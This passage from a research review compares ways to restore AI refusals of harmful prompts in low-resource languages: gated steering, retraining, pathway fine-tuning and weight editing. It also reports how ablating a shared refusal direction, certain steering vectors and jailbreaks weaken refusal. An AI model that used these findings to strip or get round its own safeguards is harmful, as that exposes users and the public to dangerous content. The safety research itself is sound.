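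The gate increased generation time by 0.7% to 2.2%, compared with 3.4% to 13.6% for CAST and 8.7% to 10.1% for AdaSteer. Its effect on general ability is less certain. Average scores on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the multiple-choice exam, rose by 0.4 points in Qwen and 0.6 in Gemma and did not change in Llama. But the scores ranged from 23.0% to 34.5% before steering, and guessing among four options gives 25%. If a model already answers Yoruba questions at chance level, its score can hardly fall, so the test reveals little about whether steering harmed its ability in Yoruba.

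Aziz and colleagues also tested harmful prompts that didn't come from machine translation alone. MultiJail uses translations by native speakers, and IndoSafety has prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in two varieties of Indonesian and in Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The harmless prompts were still everyday instructions. Gemma's best classifiers averaged 93.3% accuracy across harmful and harmless prompts on MultiJail and 90.2% on IndoSafety, while Llama's best on IndoSafety reached only 71.3%.

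With the gate on, refusal of harmful IndoSafety prompts rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. Steering every prompt raised the rates slightly more, to 71.5%, 92.7% and 62.4%. These figures cover only harmful prompts, so they are evidence that steering works on new prompts, but they don't measure whether the gate still leaves harmless ones unsteered.

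The classifiers had the most trouble with information hazards, such as requests that would leak private data. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) proposes estimating a separate risk for each category of harm and using them to set the direction and strength of steering. This might help with harms that a single score represents poorly.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Everyday instructions in any language are an easy test for a gate. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in *PatchBench*, mostly in English. For each model, they collected 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered and wrote 19 variants of each, including paraphrases, misspellings and translations into French and Spanish. For each of the 50 prompts, they also generated ten similar but harmless ones, five that kept its structure and five that reused its harmful words.

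They tested CAST, AdaSteer, steering without a gate, and the method from *AlphaSteer*. The AlphaSteer method multiplies each activation by a learned matrix and adds the result to the activation. The matrix turns harmless activations into nearly zero and harmful ones into the refusal vector, so the strength of steering depends on the prompt without an explicit decision about whether to steer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

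| Method | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless neighbours refused (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2 | 2.9 | – |
| Every prompt steered | 88.4 | 52.2 | −6.2 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 29.2 | −0.1 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 34.7 | −5.8 |
| *AlphaSteer* | 87.7 | 26.2 | −2.5 |

Each selective method still made Llama refuse at least a quarter of the harmless neighbours. CAST barely affected MMLU scores, because exam questions look nothing like the prompts that trigger it. Mistral-7B did better than Llama, refusing only 8.6% of harmless neighbours with CAST.

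Canesse and colleagues didn't test the few-shot gate, but Balani and Panda give reasons to expect similar problems with it in low-resource languages. Their English-trained classifier fell close to chance on look-alike prompts in Amharic. They argue that resetting a threshold can recover refusals even when the signal is weak, so the gate's gains aren't evidence that the model represents harm well.

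The layer the gate uses may also matter. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, Balani and Panda's classifier separated English harmful prompts from everyday instructions best at layer 13, but from harmless look-alikes best at layer 23. The few-shot gate uses layer 15, which may be too early to distinguish harmful prompts from look-alikes well. A developer could use a later layer for the gate and steer an earlier one, but that would require processing the prompt again.

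### Failures that remain

The gate's averages hide some results that would be unacceptable in a product. With target-language examples, Qwen still refused only 32.2% of harmful prompts in Amharic. In Yoruba it refused 87.2% of harmful prompts but also 48.6% of harmless ones, up from 39.8% without steering.

Aziz and colleagues divide the harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse into those the classifier misjudged as harmless and those that were steered but still not refused. The last column of the table shows an estimate of what a perfect classifier could achieve, assuming that steering would make the model refuse the missed prompts as often as it refused the steered ones.

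| Model | Classifier errors (%) | Pushed but unrefused (%) | Harmful refused now (%) | With a perfect classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.7 | 6.3 | 90.8 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 50.3 | 48.0 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2 | 67.8 | 62.6 | 70 |

Gemma mainly needs a better classifier. More examples in the target language might be enough, and so might a lower threshold, if the developer can accept more refusals of harmless prompts. The errors tend to lie close to the threshold, which suggests small adjustments could correct many of them.

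For Qwen and Llama, the estimates are close to the 71.5% and 62.4% that the models reached on IndoSafety when every prompt was steered, so better classification would still leave a large gap in both. In Amharic, Qwen refused only 38% of the harmful prompts that the gate steered, so even a perfect classifier would raise its refusal rate by about six points. In Burmese, however, classifier errors account for 89% of Qwen's remaining failures. A developer would need to separate classifier errors from steering failures for each language as well as for each model.

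If the model still does not refuse a prompt after steering, it may need stronger steering. Qwen needs stronger steering in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, but the gate uses the same strength, λ, for every language. If no strength works, the model may need a different steering direction or further training.

A gate could also learn how strongly to steer. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, trained gates that set the steering strength at every layer based on the current activation. They steered both the language of the answer and a behaviour such as refusal or humour at the same time. Their gates averaged 82.5 out of 100 on a combined score for language, behaviour and relevance, compared with 49.6 for constant strengths. But all nine of their main target languages have plenty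 of text, and the averages cover many behaviours besides refusal, so the gain might not extend to refusal in a language with less text, such as Amharic.

### When the gate misjudges a harmful prompt

CAST doesn't steer prompts it judges harmless, so if it misses a harmful prompt, the model is as likely to refuse as it was before. The few-shot gate ablates the refusal direction when it judges a prompt harmless, so if it misses a harmful prompt, a model that would have refused may now answer. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablating a refusal direction for all prompts cut refusal of harmful ones from 68% to 20%, which indicates how much a misjudgment could reduce refusal.

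This probably explains why the gate made Llama less safe when it had data only from high-resource languages. Refusal of harmful prompts fell in all six languages, from 44.8% to 25.3% in Khmer and from 38.6% to 29.0% in Swahili. The simpler explanation is that the classifier missed many harmful prompts and steering removed refusal from them, though steering by the wrong amount could also have garbled some refusals.

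The risk is greatest in languages where the model already refuses well. Gemma refuses 97.9% of harmful English prompts without steering. If the gate missed 5% of these prompts and ablation removed every refusal among them, the refusal rate would drop by almost five points, while steering the other 95% toward refusal could add only about two. To avoid this, a developer would have to detect the language of each prompt and switch the gate off for languages that don't need it.

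Zhao, Guo and colleagues found that CAST often failed against jailbreaks, which they attribute to the prompts' resemblance to harmless ones. If the few-shot gate similarly misclassified a jailbreak as harmless, it would also switch off the model's own refusal.

In return, ablation should reduce refusals of harmless prompts. It seems to have done so for Gemma in Yoruba, where the harmless refusal rate fell from 30.4% to 19.6% with high-resource data only. But on average, the gate with target-language examples raised harmless refusal by 2.8 points, so false alarms added more refusals than ablation prevented. Aziz and colleagues don't report a version that leaves prompts judged harmless unchanged. Comparing the method with such a version would show whether ablation prevents enough unnecessary refusals to justify the risk.

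## Repairing the gap at run time or in training

A developer can restore missing refusals by steering a model while it runs or by changing its weights. Steering needs little data. The few-shot gate takes 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in a new language, and Faruna used no text from the languages the method was meant to protect. A developer can also switch steering off, or adjust it for one language without changing the others. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that steering should count as a form of adaptation, not just as a tool for studying models.

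Training can also teach a model distinctions that it doesn't yet make in a language, whereas steering can use only what the activations already contain. Because training changes the weights, the repair is included when the developer releases them, but steering works only if whoever runs the model also runs the extra code.

Repairs at run time and in training can overlap. Adding the same vector to every activation in a layer is the same as adding a constant to that layer's output, so a developer could store the vector in the model itself if the model's design allows for such a constant. A gate is harder to store this way because its effect depends on the prompt.

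### Retraining on one language or twelve

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested how far safety training in one language carries over to others. They started with two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that no longer refused much because other developers had removed the refusal direction from their weights. They then retrained these models on RefusEU, their own dataset in 12 European languages. Each example has a harmful prompt, a refusal and a harmful answer, all in the same language.

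The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. For each example, it reduces

loss = −log σ(β [log(p(refusal) / p₀(refusal)) − log(p(harmful answer) / p₀(harmful answer))])

where p is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability that it gave before training, β is a constant (0.1 here), and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer.

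The table gives attack success rates, the percentage of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer. Unlike the compliance rate, this measure doesn't count harmless answers that aren't refusals. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training languages | Examples | 8B, larger | 8B, smaller | 70B, larger | 70B, smaller |
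|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training in English alone restored most of the lost safety in every language. The recovery was less complete in the 70B model, which still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian prompts and 13.5% of Slovak ones. Training in all 12 languages cut these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%.

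Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is not enough and that the twelve-language set worked best for both models. Their figures support this only for the 70B model. In the 8B model, twelve-language training gave the highest average of the four, 3.5% compared with 2.5% for English alone. The twelve-language set also has 12 times as many examples as the English one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data. Spreading 2,889 examples across the 12 languages would have shown which one mattered.

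The 8B model did well with English training, but afterwards it often didn't answer in the user's language. It answered 23.4% of Slovak prompts in Slovak, down from 73.8% before the training, and 44.6% of German prompts in German, down from 88.1%. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language.

Switching languages may partly explain why the smaller model looked safer. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained it on each of the other languages separately. After training on French, it answered only 7.6% of Slovak prompts in Slovak and gave harmful answers to 1.9%. After training on Italian, it answered 78.6% in Slovak and gave harmful answers to 25.3%. The pattern has exceptions. The model trained on Lithuanian rarely answered in Slovak but still gave harmful answers to 12.3% of prompts. DPO may have allowed the switching because both answers in each training pair are in the same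 language, so the loss doesn't directly reward staying in the user's language.

Training also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Krasnodębska and colleagues had a language model grade answers to 50 simple requests per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the smaller languages, the 8B model's average correctness score fell from 2.05 to 1.71 after training in twelve languages and to 1.14 after training in English. Global MMLU scores did not reflect this decline, changing by less than half a point on average. Some of the lost correctness may come from models refusing ordinary requests, since every preferred answer in RefusEU is a refusal, but the study did not measure how often models refused harmless requests.

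English was also a much better source language than the smallest languages. Training on Latvian alone cut the 8B model's attack success rate in Latvian from 53.9% to 8.1%, but left it at 35.0% in English. Training on English cut the Latvian rate to 6.2%, slightly more than training on Latvian did. Ivanova found a similar asymmetry between the English and Bashkir vectors.

RefusEU is a fairly easy test of transfer because all 12 languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, and the models had safety training before they lost their refusals. Restoring refusal in Slovenian may be much easier than creating it in Yoruba.

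### Training only the shared pathways

If refusal depends on a small part of a model, a developer could train only that part, which should do less damage to other abilities. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for such a part in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They studied individual neurons in the MLPs, not directions in the residual stream.

For each language, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to refusals of 802 harmful prompts and to answers to 1,000 ordinary ones. In each layer, they kept the neurons that ranked in the top 3% for refusals but not for ordinary answers. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful prompts, or if changing the first had an unusually large effect on the second. They call the linked neurons a safety pathway. A language's shared pathway is the part of its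 safety pathway that also belongs to the English one.

To test whether refusal depends on these neurons, Miao and colleagues masked them, replacing their activations with the averages for harmless prompts. The table gives attack success rates (in percent) in languages other than English.

| Model and prompts | No masking | Whole pathway masked | Shared pathway masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4 | 60.3 | 52.7 |
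| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5 | 82.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 77.4 | 79.0 |

Masking random pathways of the same size changed the rates by less than three percentage points. Refusal in these languages therefore depends on neurons that also matter for refusal in English, which agrees with the evidence from vectors. But random neurons are a weak control. Masking an equal number of safety neurons that a language does not share with English would have shown whether the shared safety neurons matter more than the others.

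The Qwen results are also odd, because masking the shared part had a larger effect than masking the whole pathway that contains it. Some of the pathway's other neurons may suppress refusal, or masking more neurons may garble the answers so that fewer count as harmful.

Miao and colleagues then trained only the weights attached to the English pathway, between 0.46% and 0.71% of each model's parameters. The training data paired harmful English prompts with refusals and added translations into the other languages. The attack success rate on MultiJail in English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili fell from 12.3% to 2.3% in Gemma and from 34.9% to 4.6% in Llama. Llama's rate fell most in the languages where it had been highest, from 52.4% to 2.0% in Korean and from 49.5% to 10.8% in Bengali.

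A comparison over 12 languages shows how much the choice of weights mattered. LoRA, a common way to save memory, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table again gives attack success rates on MultiJail.

| Model | Before | Random pathways | All weights | LoRA | Safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
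| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 26.9 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 8.3 |

In Llama, training random pathways achieved about 85% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from the data. In Gemma, training random pathways or all the weights achieved little, but LoRA did as well as training the safety pathways. Qwen was the only model in which none of the alternatives came close to the safety pathways, but the size of its improvement is uncertain because Miao and colleagues give a different starting rate on MultiJail elsewhere in the paper, 15.2%, with the same 8.3% after training.

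Training Gemma's safety pathways on English examples alone was nearly enough, bringing its five-language average down to 3.9%. Qwen's rate was still 23.4% after the same training. Gemma also improved in languages that Miao and colleagues left out of the training. Its average across five of them fell from 10.1% to 3.9%, although in Bengali it only fell from 13.0% to 7.3%.

The training didn't make the models refuse many harmless prompts. On the XSTest prompts that are harmless but resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. XSTest is in English, so these results don't show how the models treat similar prompts in Swahili.

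### Editing weights without training

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, ICML 2026) describes a method between run-time repair and training. The method changes the model's weights, but calculates the change directly instead of through many small training steps.

Liang and colleagues first tried a simpler run-time method. They identified neurons that respond very differently to harmful and harmless English prompts, and multiplied the activations of these English safety neurons by a factor α greater than 1. Harmful answers became less common in several languages, but the effect varied considerably. They attribute this variation to the safety neurons they found in low-resource languages, which were often not the English ones.

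An invented example shows why overlap matters. Suppose two English safety neurons have activations of (4, 3) on harmful English prompts and (0, 1) on their Bengali translations. Doubling the Bengali activations gives (0, 2). The first neuron stays at zero for any α, so multiplication can't reproduce the English pattern.

The weight edit is meant to produce that pattern. Let X hold the inputs to the safety neurons on harmful prompts in other languages, and X₀ their inputs on harmless prompts. Let D be the gap between the desired English activations and the current ones. Liang and colleagues look for the weight change ΔW that minimises

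‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖X₀ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The first term is small if the edit closes the gap, the second if the edit has little effect on harmless prompts, and the third if the edit itself is small. The method also restricts ΔW to a low rank, so it can act along only a few directions.

With one neuron, one input and one prompt of each kind, the solution is

Δw = x d / (x² + γx₀² + λ)

Suppose x = 2, d = 4, γ = 1 and λ is negligible. If the harmless prompt has x₀ = 0, then Δw = 8/4 = 2. This raises the harmful prompt's value by 2 × 2 = 4 and closes the gap. If the harmless prompt also has x₀ = 2, then Δw = 8/8 = 1. The edit closes only half the gap, and it raises the harmless prompt's value by the same amount. Like steering, the edit has the same effect on two prompts if the model represents them in the same way.

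Liang and colleagues compared the edit with MPO, a training method meant to make a model's preference for safe answers as strong in other languages as in English. The table gives the number of unsafe answers to 313 harmful prompts.

| Model and language | No repair | Weight edit | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Japanese | 79 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Bengali | 110 | 65 | 91 | 58 |
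| Llama-3.2-3B, Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Japanese | 39 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 11 |

The edit worked better than MPO for Llama in Japanese and Bengali, while MPO worked better for Qwen, especially in Bengali. Llama gave seven more unsafe answers in Hebrew after the edit, which could be chance. Using both methods was at least as good as using either one alone in every row.

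The edit depends on the harmless prompts used to calculate it. When Liang and colleagues left out one of their two usual sets of these prompts, the maths accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B dropped from 18.4% to 11.0%. They measured side effects with maths problems and exam questions, which don't show whether the edited models refuse ordinary requests more often.

### Side effects of steering and training

Steering requires access to a model's activations. A company that uses a model through an API usually doesn't have that access, so it has to rely on the provider. Anyone who runs the model themselves has to add the steering code and keep it working when the model changes.

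Vectors for different purposes can also interfere with one another. A developer might steer a model's tone or personality as well as its refusals. If the vector v for tone has cosine similarity c with the refusal direction, adding it m times changes the projection on that direction by

m |v| c

With m = 1.5, |v| = 5 and c = −0.3, the projection changes by −2.25. A harmful prompt with a projection of 6 would fall to 3.75, and a model that refuses only when the projection is above 5 would answer it.

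Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found this effect in real models. They steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness, then gave them harmful prompts. Steering Qwen2.5-14B toward self-awareness raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. Most changes without a jailbreak were below 15 percentage points, and some vectors made models safer.

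Li and colleagues tested the vectors against a jailbreak that dictates how the answer must begin. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction predicted the change in attack success well, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no clear relationship.

The obvious remedy is to remove the refusal component from the vector before using it. In a follow-up study, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that this helped only a little. They instead searched for a unit vector q whose removal makes steering safe again:

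v′ = v − q(qᵀv)

The search looks for a q that restores refusals of harmful prompts, while limiting changes to the intended behaviour and refusals of harmless prompts. Li and Kasneci call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to the conditional steering method of the same name. The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, across the behaviours and jailbreaks they tested.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
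|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The learned direction probably works better because refusal depends on more than one direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. Both studies of these side effects used English prompts. In a language where harmful prompts lie only just inside the refusal region, a small push the wrong way could eliminate many more refusals than it would in English, so a correction fitted on English might not be enough.

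Training can also weaken safety. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and describes one in which fine-tuning a model on harmless data in a new language made it less safe. It also discusses *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, in which Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained open models to imitate refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. This raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 percentage points, apparently because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Filtering those out reduced the problem.

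A repair made in a model's weights may not last once the weights are public. When many languages share a refusal direction, anyone who removes it from an open-weight model can disable refusal in all of those languages at once.

### Steering and training on the same prompts

Few studies compare the two approaches directly. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer in other languages as it does when it can also see the English prompt. Its baselines include a steering method based on the refusal direction of Wang and colleagues. The table gives average attack success rates on MultiJail in ten languages and accuracy on MMMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice exam, as percentages.

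| Method | Qwen3-8B, attacks | Qwen3-8B, exam | Llama-3-8B, attacks | Llama-3-8B, exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 64.7 | 21.2 | 48.2 |
| Steering | 23.5 | 64.6 | 22.4 | 44.0 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 17.1 | 59.2 | 8.5 | 17.7 |
| DPO | 19.5 | 65.2 | 8.4 | 41.5 |
| MPO | 12.4 | 64.8 | 11.8 | 47.9 |
| Self-distillation | 10.0 | 66.8 | 2.0 | 48.2 |

Steering didn't make either model safer, while every kind of training in the table did. This is surprising, because when Wang and colleagues added the English vector to similar models, compliance fell to nearly zero in most languages. Qin and colleagues may have steered much more gently, though their steering was strong enough to lower Llama's exam score by four points. Wang and colleagues' method also has no gate, so the comparison doesn't show how selective steering would have done.

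Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama safer but reduced its exam accuracy to 17.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The model had probably stopped answering in the required format, and may have been refusing the questions.

Qin and colleagues count unintelligible answers as successful attacks, which strongly affects Qwen's results in Swahili. Qwen's attack success rate in Swahili was 94.9% before any repair and 94.3% with steering. One version of self-distillation lowered it to 63.8%, but only 6.7% of all answers were unsafe, while 57.1% were unintelligible. The model reasoned safely in English and then failed to write a proper answer in Swahili.

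In the study, generating the answers with GPT-4o cost about $650 for ordinary fine-tuning and $1,200 for the preference methods, while steering and self-distillation cost essentially nothing. These sums exclude the computing power for training, but they are small for a company that develops models. Other methods also need no answers in the target language. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes one that makes a model's representations of a prompt more consistent across languages. The shortage of data is therefore a stronger reason to use steering for languages that translation systems handle badly than for other languages.

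No study has compared the few-shot gate with retraining on the same models, languages and prompts. Krasnodębska, Miao, Liang and their colleagues tested training or weight edits but did not use a refusal vector as a baseline, while Aziz and colleagues compared their gate only with other steering methods. Their results also can't be compared directly, because refusal rates and attack success rates count confused or harmless answers differently.

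### Choosing a repair for each kind of failure

Steering is a sensible first choice where harmful prompts are well separated from harmless ones but don't reach the refusal region, as with Gemma in Swahili. The few-shot gate worked well on Gemma, and so did English safety training in Miao and colleagues' experiments. A developer who runs the model as a service could therefore start with a gate, while one who releases the weights would do better to train or edit the model.

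Steering and the weight edit can do little when a model barely separates harmful from harmless prompts, as seems to be the case for Llama and Qwen in Zulu and Guaraní. The model probably has to learn more of the language first, and Ivanova recommends better multilingual data coverage as well as safety interventions. Training on refusals alone would be risky, because a model that can't recognise harm in Guaraní could reduce its loss by refusing everything in that language. The training data would also need harmless requests, including some worded like harmful ones.

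This advice is based more on reasoning than on experiments. The training studies cover languages such as Latvian, Bengali, Nepali and Swahili, which have more text for models to learn from than Guaraní does. They also mainly report attack success rates, which can fall because a model recognises harm better or because it refuses more requests of all kinds.

A third kind of failure occurs when a model represents harm but doesn't refuse, even when steered strongly. Qwen2.5-7B seems to fail this way in Amharic. Training the safety pathways may be the best option here, since it worked in Qwen3-8B when LoRA and full fine-tuning achieved little. Miao and colleagues argue that harmful prompts in other languages don't reach the pathways that produce refusal, although the model understands them. But part of their evidence for this understanding is an example in which the model answers a general-knowledge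 question correctly, which doesn't guarantee that it recognises harm.

Before choosing any of these repairs, a developer should check that the model can write an intelligible refusal in the language. If it can't, as with Qwen3-8B in Swahili, translation may help until a better model is available. For ordinary tasks in the smaller RefusEU languages, the 8B model gave more fluent and more correct answers when another model translated the request into English and the answer back. Translation would also let the model refuse harmful requests as it does in English, if their harmful meaning survived the translation.

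A developer can also use a gate while preparing a longer-term repair through training. Training changes the activations, so the developer would have to refit or remove the gate afterward. Otherwise, the gate might steer the wrong prompts because its threshold was chosen for the old model.
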